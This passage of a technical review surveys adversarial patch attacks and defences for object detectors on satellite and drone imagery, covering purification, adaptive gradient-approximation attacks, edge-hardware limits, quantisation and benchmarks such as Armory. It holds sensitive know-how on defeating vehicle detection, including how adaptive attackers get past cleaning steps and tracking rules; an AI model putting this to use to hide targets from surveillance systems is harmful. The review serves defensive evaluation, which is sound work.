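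Too little noise leaves the adversarial pattern in place, and too much destroys the picture. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, choose the amount by trying 12 noise levels on 100 attacked images. They keep the level at which the features of the purified images are most similar to those of clean training images. Their method needs only one diffusion model per dataset, whatever the attack. But choosing the level requires 100 images altered by the same kind of attack, which are hard to collect when nobody has noticed an attack.

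Yu's team tested purification on scene classification and segmentation but not detection. On the UC Merced aerial scenes, an iterative attack cut a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to zero, and purification restored it to 66.5%. On AID, purification restored accuracy to 56.4%, while an older defence built on a different kind of generative model reached 61.3%. When the team purified AID images with the diffusion model trained on UC Merced, accuracy was only 37.4%, so an operator would probably need a new model for each type of imagery.

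In segmentation of aerial images with 9-centimetre pixels, a strong attack cut one network's share of correctly labelled pixels from 83.6% to 59.2%, and purification raised it to 77.8%. This measure can hide the loss of small objects, because large areas such as roofs and fields make up most of the pixels. None of the attacks was designed to get past the purification step, and the team does not report how purification affects clean images.

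### Combining sensors instead

*Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* (Chen and Chu, 2023) proposes the Adaptive Defense Pipeline, which combines detection scores from an optical camera, an infrared camera and a radar. It requires neither cleaning nor retraining. The pipeline weights the scores according to the weather, so radar counts for more under thick cloud. If the combined score reaches 45%, a person checks the result.

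In ten simulated missions, the pipeline found the target nine times, compared with five for the optical camera, six for infrared and eight for radar. But Chen and Chu drew the sensors' success rates at random in a wargame and did not run a detector or an attack. Their published scores show that the weighting was unnecessary, because accepting a score of at least 45% from any one sensor would have found the target in the same nine missions. Every mission had a target, so the simulation could not measure false alarms.

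### When the target looks like the attack

Cleaning methods target small areas of strong contrast or unusual texture, and vehicles in satellite images often look like this. A car of 15 by 6 pixels spans two or three JPEG blocks, so nearly all the detail that distinguishes it from the road lies within a block. A median filter 5 pixels wide deletes any stripe 2 pixels wide, such as a windscreen or the gap between two parked cars.

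The xView results show this drop in clean mAP most clearly. The table gives the share of the undefended clean mAP that each method removed on xView and on COCO's everyday photographs.

| Cleaning step | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 7% | 14% |
| smoothing | 6% | 20% |
| LGS | 13% | 30% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% |

The loss is two to three times as large on overhead images for every method except SAC. Object size is a likely reason, though the datasets and trained detectors differ in other ways. In the ARMOR tests, where the cars were much larger, cleaning barely changed confidence on clean images.

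SAC's perfect score on clean images depends on its network raising no false alarms. If the network mistook a car for a patch, shape completion would black out a square at least 25 pixels wide, covering the car and perhaps its neighbours. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on people wearing harmless random patterns, a Faster R-CNN scored 88.5% AP without SAC and 48.5% with it. The paper does not give the cause, but SAC may have mistaken the patterned clothing for patches and erased it.

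Repainting can also erase the car, even when the defence locates the patch correctly. The cascade defence widens each suspicious area by two pixels on every side, so a 4 by 3 pixel patch on a car's roof becomes an 8 by 7 pixel hole, which removes about half of the car. The repainting network then works from a region five times as wide and high as the hole. The rest of the car makes up only about 3% of that region, so the network will probably fill the hole with road.

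Diffusion purification could leave a small car visible but erase the details that identify it. Noise of 40 brightness levels averages out to about 4 over the car's 90 pixels, so a clear difference in brightness from the road should survive. Over an 8-pixel windscreen, the noise averages about 14, enough to hide faint details that distinguish a car from a skip, for example. *DBLP* (2025), which proposes a faster form of purification, also warns that too many diffusion steps can destroy an image's meaningful content. No published test appears to measure how diffusion purification affects the detection of small objects in overhead images.

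### Attackers who know about the cleaning step

An adaptive attacker treats the cleaning step c and the detector f as one system and looks for an image x that still causes an error after cleaning. Standard PGD can fail here for a misleading reason. Rounding in JPEG, for example, gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD doesn't know which way to change the pixels. A common solution is to run the real cleaning step but calculate the gradient as if cleaning had left the image unchanged:

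$$\nabla_x L\big(f(c(x))\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=c(x)}$$

This approximation is often good enough because a useful cleaning step changes most images only slightly. If the cleaning is random, the attacker can average the gradient over several runs.

A test against an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning therefore shows only that it disrupts a pattern designed without it in mind, not whether another pattern of the same size would survive. Neither the cascade defence nor the diffusion defence of Yu and colleagues has been tested against a pattern designed to survive the cleaning, so their scores are upper limits on their robustness.

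Such scores can fall sharply in later tests, as they did for diffusion purification of tiny photographs. DiffPure, a well-known method, originally scored 71.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Another team later measured 51.1%, and *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% under a stronger adaptive attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test of diffusion models in which accuracy fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness. A real attacker usually can't do that, so the result mainly shows that much of the protection comes from unpredictability.

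### Eleven patch defences retested

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) retested 11 patch defences on pictures of pedestrians and concluded that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. The table covers seven of the defences that clean the image or filter out suspected patches. The scores are AP50 for people, averaged over 11 detectors, with patches designed against the detector alone.

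| Defence | How it works | AP50, unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 30.7 | – |
| SAC | network trained to find patches | 60.9 | easily bypassed |
| LGS | reduces sharp contrast | 71.6 | bypassed by smoother patches |
| NutNet | generative model | 76.5 | more affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.2 | less affected than NutNet |
| Jedi | looks for unusually complex texture | 58.9 | relatively robust |
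| Zmask | looks for unusually strong features | 56.7 | relatively robust |
| PAD | compares regions, then outlines objects with a large segmentation model | 76.1 | largely unaffected |

Apart from PAD, the defences that held up best against adaptive attacks were among the weakest against attacks made without knowledge of the defence. A developer who compared defences on the second kind of attack, as is usual, would pick NutNet and overlook this pattern. Jedi and Zmask may have a sounder basis for robustness because they look for properties that a patch needs to work. An attacker who removes those properties to hide the patch also weakens it.

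Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's robustness to its complex model and DIFFender's to its randomness, both of which make the gradient harder for an attacker to use. A better attack might still defeat both defenses, since RobustDet also seemed robust until Li's team attacked it with smaller steps.

This result for SAC conflicts with the xView test, in which SAC lost only about a point when the attacker adapted. The two tests used different images, patches and attack goals, and the xView patches were not on the objects. SAC's performance also depends heavily on the patches in its training data. The original SAC made almost no difference against two kinds of natural-looking patch. Retraining it on Zheng's larger patch collection raised AP50 under one unfamiliar pattern from 4.2% to 71.3%.

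PAD did worse on photographs of printed patches, where several other methods overtook it. It found the patches, but it also tended to remove people, mistaking them for patches. It takes about 30 seconds per image. At that speed, a Gaofen-2 scene of roughly 1,200 tiles would take ten hours, and each tile has about six times as many pixels as Zheng's test images.

### One pattern against several defences

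Removing a pattern that covers the whole object also removes the object. Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness with one printed shirt and pair of trousers, which two people wore in turn. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.1% of images. Against nine defended versions of the detector, the attack's success rate ranged from 64.8% to 98.4%.

Five of the nine defences cleaned the image. The attack's success rate was 69.5% against an entropy-based method called IDBD, 82.8% against LGS and 87.5% against Jedi. SAC and NAPGuard, another patch finder, left it unchanged from the rate with no defence. The team had not designed the pattern against any of these five, so the attacker did not need to know about them. The adversarially trained detector did best, limiting the success rate to 64.8%, although the pattern had targeted it directly.

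The closest equivalent in aerial imagery is a vehicle wrapped in printed film or an aircraft under a patterned cover. The field trial with a wrapped Peugeot found a much weaker effect, but it did not include a cleaning step. Zhang's result does not carry over directly to satellite images, because a distant camera blurs the pattern, but it does show that a defence tuned to small patches can fail when the pattern is larger.

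### The case for cleaning anyway

Cleaning the image works even when users cannot retrain the detector, perhaps because they bought it or have no labelled images. It can also require much less computation to prepare. On xView, SAC trained for three hours on one graphics card and then for about four hours on ten. Adversarially training the detector took about 120 hours on ten cards and gave far less protection in Liu's test.

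Cleaning also increases the computation an attack needs. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one experimental attack on a diffusion defence used about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time. A more successful attack took two cards two days and left only 9 of 64 images correctly classified. It used about an hour and a half of graphics-card time per image, which could deter a casual attacker but not a government. An attacker with a reusable printed pattern would also need to do this computation only once, while the operator must clean every tile.

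Protection against attackers who don't know about the cleaning step also has some value, since many people could download a public detector and print a patch made for it. An operator who relies on this protection should keep the cleaning method secret and measure how it affects the detection of small objects in clean images from the same camera.

Using the cleaning step as an alarm would avoid some of the damage. The operator could run the detector on both the original and the cleaned image, keep the detections from both, and send any disagreement to a person. A car that cleaning erased would still appear in the detections from the original image. This doubles the detector's work and adds false alarms, and none of the tests on overhead imagery described here tried it. For video, Woo and Lee suggest looking for abnormal patterns on vehicles and checking whether detections stay consistent from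 frame to frame, which could flag a suspicious car without erasing it.

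## Small detectors on drones and edge hardware

A drone that detects objects on board runs its detector on a small computer that shares a battery with the motors. Engineers call this kind of computer edge hardware because it processes images beside the camera rather than in a data centre. Nvidia rates the Jetson AGX Xavier, a board for robots and drones, at 10 to 30 watts, while a desktop graphics card can draw 250 watts.

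Developers therefore choose small models. Wang and colleagues compare YOLOv11n, with about 3 million parameters and 5 MB of storage, with YOLOv3, which has more than 60 million and takes 241 MB. Both would fit in the memory of a recent board, so time and power are usually the tighter limits.

### Thirty-three milliseconds per frame

At 30 frames a second, the detector and any defence have 33 ms for each frame. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) gives 18 to 20 ms for YOLOv8n, another very small model, on a Jetson Xavier NX. That leaves about 14 ms for a defence and everything else the computer has to do.

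*AdROD* compares the run times of several defences for road vehicles. A small YOLO model takes 15 ms per image on the AGX Xavier, so at most two passes fit into 33 ms. The table converts the relative run times into milliseconds on that board. The last column gives the success rate of patches that were designed against the undefended detector and placed on cars.

| Defence | Time per frame | Clean mAP50 on COCO | Patch success on cars |
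|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 ms | 56.2% | 91% |
| adversarial training on stop signs | 15 ms | 53.9% | 61% |
| LGS | 16 ms | 47.2% | 65% |
| SAC | 84 ms | 55.8% | 64% |
| JPEG compression | 100 ms | 53.7% | 90% |
| AdROD, always on | 185 ms | 54.1% | 25% |
| ObjectSeeker | 1,440 ms | 55.7% | 91% |

The conversion is rough because JPEG compression runs on the main processor and its relative running time varies between machines. ObjectSeeker runs the detector many times with different parts of the image masked. According to Wang and colleagues, randomised smoothing, which combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image, needs thousands of passes per frame. A thousand passes would take 15 seconds on this board.

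For each frame, AdROD uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors, so the attacker cannot know exactly which models to fool. It also shuffles the pixels within each 4 by 4 block, in a different order for each detector. It gave the best protection in the table, but it is far too slow to run at 30 frames a second. The shuffling could also be a problem in aerial images, where a car of 15 by 6 pixels spans only a few blocks.

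Only adversarial training and LGS fit within the hardware's limits, and LGS lowers clean accuracy by nine points. Adversarial training adds nothing to the run time because all the extra computation happens during training. A detector trained against patches on stop signs still resisted patches on cars about as well as LGS and SAC did.

A drone that maps a car park may need only ten frames a second, which leaves 100 ms per frame, enough to run SAC. But a high-resolution frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels needs 24 tiles of 640 pixels a side, even without overlap, so the undefended detector alone would take about 360 ms. Shrinking the whole frame to 640 pixels wide is much faster, but it reduces a car's length from 90 pixels to 15.

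### Can a small model learn to be robust?

Adversarial training is the natural choice for a drone if a small model can learn from it, but the usual worry is that small models lack the capacity. A robust model has to give the right answer for every permitted perturbation of each image, which takes a more complicated decision boundary than getting only the clean image right. Some of the small networks that Mądry's team trained against PGD learned nothing.

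Most of the evidence on model size and robustness comes from classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that, after adversarial training, versions of one classifier with more filters were more robust, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that larger models tend to be more robust within one family, but that there is little correlation between size and robustness across families.

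*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a formula in which attack success falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Going from 3 million to 60 million parameters would therefore lower attack success by about 17 points. But the formula averages over random perturbations, masks, pasted objects and natural changes to the image, so it does not predict how well a detector would withstand PGD.

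Canady, Zhou and colleagues at Vanderbilt University ran the most direct test on detectors in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems* (2022). They trained YOLOv3 and the much smaller YOLOv3-tiny on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, plus images attacked in four ways with perturbation budgets of 8, 16 and 32. This raised mAP under attack by up to 17 points for YOLOv3 but only 1 to 2 points for YOLOv3-tiny. Clean mAP fell by 1 to 3 points, from baselines of about 45% for YOLOv3 and between 20% and 25% for YOLOv3-tiny.

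Canady and colleagues suspect that the tiny model has too few weights to benefit from the extra data. Too little training could also explain the result. They report 50,000 iterations for YOLOv3 and 100 or 200 for YOLOv3-tiny, so if both counts use the same unit, the tiny model was barely trained. They also appear to have prepared the test attacks in advance on ordinary models, so the gains may not hold against an attacker who targets the retrained detector.

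A second version of the method replaced some clean training images with attacked ones, rather than adding attacked images to the full clean set. YOLOv3's gain under attack then exceeded 25 points in some cases, and Faster R-CNN gained 10 to 15 points without losing accuracy on clean images. On a Jetson TX2, the edge models took 50 to 350 ms per image, so none reached 30 frames a second even without an added defence. Simulated camera shake, which any drone may experience, cut YOLOv3-tiny's mAP to zero with or without training on attacked images.

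Evidence is mixed on whether smaller undefended detectors are easier to fool. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that larger YOLOv8 models take more attack steps and more visible noise to fool. On VisDrone, however, a patch transferred almost perfectly from a small YOLOv5 to a large one. ARMOR improved the robustness of the 3-million-parameter YOLOv11n, though only against a patch made for another model. Small size could plausibly hinder adversarial training, but nobody has yet tested this on overhead images with equally well-trained models and attacks made for each.

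### Fewer bits and fewer weights

Developers also compress a trained model before they install it. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32, and pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little. Both change the network's outputs, so an object that scored just above the detection threshold can fall just below it.

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, measured the effect on YOLO12 detectors running on a desktop graphics card. The table covers the smallest and largest models. The last column, calculated from their results, is for images with strong random noise.

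| Model and precision | Time per image | Clean mAP | mAP with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest, 32-bit | 3.8 ms | 40.5% | 16.5% |
| smallest, 16-bit | 2.2 ms | 40.4% | 16.5% |
| smallest, 8-bit | 2.6 ms | 33.3% | 13.1% |
| largest, 32-bit | 61.3 ms | 55.1% | 40.1% |
| largest, 16-bit | 18.2 ms | 55.1% | 40.1% |
| largest, 8-bit | 18.4 ms | 52.0% | 34.0% |

The smallest model lost the most clean accuracy at 8 bits, and noise hurt it far more than it hurt the largest model at any precision. On the card tested, 16-bit arithmetic was at least as fast as 8-bit, with almost no loss of accuracy. 8-bit arithmetic may work better on other hardware, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* describes the newer YOLO26 as keeping nearly all its accuracy at that precision. Karimov and colleagues tested accidental damage but no attacks.

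Rounding inside a network, like the rounding in JPEG compression, can either absorb a perturbation or enlarge it. This fits a result cited in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), that quantised classifiers resist small perturbations better but large ones worse. The same review cites evidence that rounding hides the gradient from an attacker, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

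Quantisation weakens patches less than it weakens faint noise. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) designed patches on full-precision classifiers and tested them on quantised ones. On small CIFAR-10 images, the patches succeeded more than 70% of the time against most 2-bit models. On ImageNet, success against one classifier fell from 98% to 52% at 2 bits, which is a substantial reduction but not enough to serve as a defence. An attacker with a copy of the quantised model could also design the patch on that model.

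Guesmi and colleagues also found that quantising after training lowered clean accuracy by 13 points for an adversarially trained classifier and by 7.5 for an ordinary one. Their PGD figures are less useful because the attack was probably weak. The full-precision adversarially trained classifier lost under four points at a budget of about 8, while the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison lost 18 under AutoAttack.

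Further training after compression may restore some of the lost robustness. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that briefly training compressed classifiers on attacked images made them about as robust as fully adversarially trained ones. For detectors, *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2021) covers pruning, but only under accidental distortions, whose effects varied widely by type. Nobody appears to have published attack tests on a pruned or quantised overhead detector after adversarial training. Developers should therefore run the final attack tests on the compressed model they will deploy, not the original.

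### Restoring the car under the patch

Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, designed a defence for drones that is small enough to run before every detection. It is a network of 1.2 million parameters that reconstructs the parts of vehicles hidden by patches. They covered vehicles in VisDrone images with patches of ordinary textures and trained the network to reproduce the original pixels. The training used neither adversarial patches nor the detector being protected, so an operator can change the detector without retraining the defence.

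Seven detectors with 7 to 21 million parameters had an AP between 54% and 61% on clean images. Adversarial patches covering a fifth of each vehicle's bounding box cut this to between 4% and 20%. Among these detectors, model size did not predict how much AP fell. The patches hid 84% of the vehicles on average without the defence and 59% with it.

Plain grey patches of the same size hid 53% of the vehicles from the undefended detectors. The restorer therefore reduced the effect of adversarial patches to roughly that of grey ones, and most of the remaining effect may come simply from covering the vehicle. The restorer helped less against the grey patches, lowering their success by about 13% in relative terms.

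Pathak and colleagues report that the restorer added about 4% to the processing time per image, but they do not name the hardware. Their written results don't give clean AP with the restorer running, so its effect on ordinary accuracy is unclear. They designed the patches against the detectors alone and acknowledge that the restorer would probably miss patterns unlike the training textures. They also removed objects smaller than 0.1% of the image, or about 20 by 20 pixels at the detector's input size. The only physical evidence is one picture of a toy car.

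### A detector that also reports patches

Another approach is to train the detector to recognise patches as a class of object. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) introduced this for detecting people. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, AP was 80.3%, compared with 61.7% for the best adversarially trained model. Adding the class lowered AP on clean images by only 1.4 points.

In *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) extended the idea to drones and robots that follow a target. Their detector, Ad_YOLO+, adds a patch-detection layer to YOLOv5x, the largest of the five YOLOv5 models they considered. They trained it on COCO photographs and on VisDrone images with patches over the objects. It reached 85.4% on clean COCO images and 74.6% on attacked images from the combined dataset.

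Ad_YOLO+ takes 56 ms per frame (18 frames a second) on an RTX 2080 Ti. That exceeds the 33 ms budget even on a desktop card, and a drone's computer would be slower. In simulated tracking, it scored an AP50 of 71.4% under attack, compared with 8.8% for an undefended YOLOv5s, but it is a much larger model as well as having the patch class.

Gu and colleagues call the 74.6% "provable" accuracy, which they define as the share of images whose predictions are mathematically guaranteed. Such a guarantee requires a proof covering every possible patch within stated limits of size and position. The paper gives no such proof, and its figures come from running the detector on particular patches. It also reports that Ad_YOLO+ failed to detect patches made from other datasets. The 74.6% is therefore best read as ordinary measured accuracy.

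In this paper, "adaptive" means that the patch changes size and position to follow the target from frame to frame. The patches were apparently designed using ordinary YOLOv5 models, so the tests do not cover an attacker who tries to hide both the car and the patch from Ad_YOLO+.

### Several views of the same car

A moving drone can photograph a car from many heights and angles, and a patch has to work in every view to keep the car hidden. If a patch hides the car in 59% of views and the results are independent, it hides the car in all three of three views only 21% of the time. If the patch always works in either all three views or none, the figure stays at 59%.

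Neighbouring frames are close to the second case. A drone flying at 10 metres a second, 60 metres above a car, moves 33 centimetres between frames, which changes the viewing angle by about 0.3 degrees. A change of 30 degrees takes 35 metres of flight, or just over 100 frames. A few widely spaced views should therefore help more than many consecutive ones, and they leave more time to process each view.

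In AdROD's road test, the effect of a printed patch on a stop sign depended on distance. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres away, but it hid the sign in every frame from 8 to 4 metres and in 46% of frames closer than that. An on-demand version of AdROD uses this pattern by tracking each object with the ordinary detector and switching on the generated detectors only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames.

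On-demand AdROD ran at 69 frames a second with no attack and about 14 during one, and it cut the patch's average success to 5.8%. *ARES* (2025) similarly turns on a slower, robust detector only when needed, and reports up to 8.9 times the baseline frame rate. Running the defense only when needed would save a drone power in normal flight, but its computer would still miss the 33 ms budget during an attack. On-demand AdROD also can't recover an object that the detector never detected. A drone that approaches from far enough away may detect a car before the camera can resolve the patch, but one that takes off beside the car may not.

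None of these tests covers an attacker who knows how a system combines several views from a drone. Wang and colleagues used defence-aware patches on pictures from a moving drone, but they scored each image separately. The AdROD paper tested attacks that accounted for its random detectors, which raised the success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. Those attacks targeted the always-on version and ignored the tracking rule. An attacker who knew that rule could try to keep the car hidden from the moment it came into view, or make its bounding box shrink gradually so that the disappearance looked natural.

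A fair test would let the attacker design one printable patch for the whole flight path and target the tracker as well as the detector. It would count both the cars the drone never reported from any position and the false alarms that accumulate when the software accepts a detection from any single view.

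## Benchmarks and measures of robustness

The same detections can look robust by one measure and fragile by another. Suppose an image contains ten cars, and a detector finds each one with a confidence of 0.9 and reports nothing else. The table compares three hypothetical attacks. One halves the confidence for every car, one hides five cars completely, and one adds ten false boxes with a confidence of 0.95.

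| Measure | No attack | Scores halved | Five cars hidden | False boxes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Mean confidence in the real cars | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Cars missed at a threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| False alarms at a threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Halving the scores hides all ten cars from an operator who sees only boxes scored above 0.5, yet AP stays perfect because it depends on the order of the boxes, and no false box outranks a car. Mean confidence is the same for this attack as for the one that hides five cars. Mean confidence also leaves out false boxes, so it doesn't change in the last column, where half of the boxes on the operator's screen are false.

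The relative drop in mAP is the mAP lost under attack divided by the clean mAP. It helps when comparing detectors with different clean accuracies, but it can make a defence that lowers clean accuracy look better than it is, because a lower clean score reduces the relative drop even if the score under attack doesn't improve.

Studies define attack success rate differently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes one study that counts an image as a success if the detector gives the victim object the attacker's chosen class, in a box with an IoU above 0.3. Another requires an IoU of 0.5 for a correct detection, and a confidence threshold that varies by detector. In studies of overhead imagery, Dai's team used the term for the share of mAP lost, while Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas used it for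 the share of cars that the detector no longer found. A success rate based on missed objects ignores false alarms, so Guo and colleagues sensibly report AP50 beside it.

For defences that search for patches, accuracy in locating them is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet best protected the detection of people.

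### Armory's satellite test

Armory is a public testbed from GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, GARD sought defences against broad categories of attack, because existing defences worked only against particular attacks. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA was passing the programme's tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

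Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation*, last updated in July 2021, gives results for 100 test images. It labels the protected model only as "defended", but Armory's *Scenarios* lists JPEG compression as the baseline defence for this test and Faster R-CNN as the detector.

| Attack | Patch width | mAP, no defence | mAP, JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.284 | 0.232 |
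| Masked PGD | 50 pixels | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Masked PGD | 75 pixels | 0.071 | 0.094 |
| Masked PGD | 100 pixels | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 pixels | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 pixels | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 pixels | 0.173 | 0.165 |

Compression lowered mAP under four of the six attacks. Its largest gain was 0.023, against the 75-pixel patch, but it lowered mAP on clean images by 0.052. If overall mAP were a weighted average of the scores on attacked and clean images, the defence would raise it only when attackers had altered more than about 70% of the images.

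The relative drop in mAP can be misleading. Under the 50-pixel Masked PGD patch, the detector defended with compression ended with a slightly lower mAP than the undefended one, even though it lost 40% of its mAP and the undefended detector lost 50%.

Differences of a few thousandths mean little with 100 images. Against the undefended detector, for instance, the 100-pixel Masked PGD patch did slightly less damage than the 75-pixel one. The defended scores are closer to those Liu and colleagues measured on xView against an adaptive attacker than to those against an attacker unaware of the defense, so Armory's attack probably accounted for the compression.

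### Armory's simulated overhead scenes

Armory also uses scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, viewed from street level and from above. Each scene contains a green panel that the software replaces with the attacker's patch, adjusted to the scene's lighting. In early overhead results from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, one patch attack cut mAP from 0.65 to 0.05 and raised false alarms from about 3 to 56 per image.

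The next table gives results from a later version on 25 overhead images. The Adversarial Patch attack in the table needs a gradient through the whole system, while Robust DPatch is generally weaker.

| Input | Defence | Attack | mAP | Share of objects found | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | none | none | 0.74 | 80% | 3.6 |
| Colour | none | Robust DPatch | 0.32 | 78% | 30.3 |
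| Colour | none | Adversarial Patch | 0.00 | 0% | 100.0 |
| Colour | JPEG | none | 0.61 | 56% | 2.6 |
| Colour | JPEG | Robust DPatch | 0.41 | 55% | 28.8 |
| Colour and depth | none | none | 0.78 | 85% | 3.0 |
| Colour and depth | none | Robust DPatch | 0.77 | 85% | 4.9 |
| Colour and depth | none | Adversarial Patch | 0.20 | 30% | 92.7 |

Robust DPatch more than halved the undefended detector's mAP, nearly all of it through false alarms, and hid almost no objects. JPEG compression, used as a defence, raised mAP under attack from 0.32 to 0.41 but reduced the share of objects found from 78% to 55%. The defence therefore makes the detector much worse for someone searching for vehicles, despite the higher mAP.

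The choice of attack matters just as much. With a depth image as a second input, the detector looks almost immune to Robust DPatch, but the Adversarial Patch attack still removes three quarters of its mAP. Armory tested JPEG compression on colour images only against Robust DPatch, the weaker attack, because the developers' version of the compression is not fully differentiable. The figure of exactly 100 false alarms per image is probably due to a limit on how many boxes the detector can output, so the true effect could be larger.

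### Shared images from DIOR and DOTA

*Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* selected 2,000 images from the DIOR test set and 2,000 from the DOTA validation set. Pei and Sun (2024) released them as DIOR-A and DOTA-A in *Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*. Both datasets contain clean, labelled images, and each user has to supply the attack. This is better than storing attacked images, because an attack has to change when the defence does, whereas the snow and blur in DOTA-C can be fixed in advance.

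The team tested seven undefended detectors and cut the DOTA images into 800 × 800-pixel tiles. The attack used ε = 10 and altered selected parts of each object, which made up about 6% of all pixels on DIOR-A and 3% on DOTA-A.

| Images | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DIOR-A | 87.3–89.5% | 20.3–51.9% |
| DOTA-A | 62.2–69.7% | 17.1–39.4% |

The attack took ten steps of size 1, just enough to reach the edge of the budget. A pixel that moved once in the wrong direction could end no more than 8 from its original value, so more steps might lower these scores further. Attacking the box as well as the class lowered mAP on DIOR-A from 55.2% to 47.8% for Faster R-CNN and from 55.8% to 47.0% for FCOS.

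DIOR-A and DOTA-A provide common images, but no fixed attack budget and no scores for defended detectors, so two teams that use the same 2,000 images may still get results that can't be compared.

A ranking of detectors under one attack can also not hold under another. Mei and colleagues ranked detectors on DOTA under four patch attacks and seven kinds of accidental noise or weather. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 took the top two places on clean images and under all seven accidental disturbances. A different detector came first under each patch attack, and these were Swin Transformer, Cascade R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and VFNet.

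### The February 2026 benchmark

Winter and colleagues tested four recent whole-image attacks on seven detectors. The detectors were trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC, so none of the results concern overhead imagery. CAA and EBAD mainly cause wrong classes, OSFD distorts the detector's features and causes several kinds of error, and PhantomSponges uses one universal pattern to create false objects. The team found no recent whole-image attack that makes objects vanish and has public code, so the benchmark omits the failure that matters most to someone looking for hidden vehicles.

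The benchmark does not equalise the size of the perturbations across attacks. The team ran the attacks mostly at their default settings and measured the perturbations afterwards. In EBAD, the setting ε limits the total change to a pixel, but in CAA it limits only the change per step. OSFD with ε = 5 changed pixels by up to 7.

The team prefers to measure an attack's size with LPIPS, which passes the original and attacked images through a trained network and measures how much their features differ. OSFD was the mildest attack by the largest change to any pixel, at 7, but its LPIPS score was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD with a limit of 10. A fair comparison would adjust each attack to the same LPIPS score, or another common limit, before comparing the damage.

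Two further measures separate finding an object from classifying it. APloc is AP with all classes merged into one, so a wrong class doesn't count as an error. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of all real objects that the detector both finds and classifies correctly. Attacking YOLOv3 with EBAD lowered APloc by 19.5% and CSR by 51.0%, which means the detector still found many objects but gave them the wrong class. Missed objects also lower CSR, so it doesn't measure classification alone.

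The next table shows what percentage of its clean mAP each detector lost. The attacker used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together to make CAA, and the model in brackets to make each of the others.

| Target | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | PhantomSponges (YOLOv3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
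| FCOS | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| YOLOX | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin-T | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| DINO with Swin-L | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD transferred best by a wide margin, and removed about 90% of the mAP of DETR, a transformer-based detector. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to such detectors, but their results clearly support this only for DINO. DINO lost the most mAP when the attack was generated on Mask R-CNN, the only source model that also had a Swin backbone. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that sharing a backbone helps attacks transfer. The benchmark included no direct attacks on DINO, so its score is not evidence that it would withstand an attacker who had a copy of the model.

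### Which training mix did best

The team then fine-tuned detectors on VOC images that it had attacked beforehand. The table gives mAP in per cent for YOLOv3.

| Training images | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD (YOLOv3) | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean only | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
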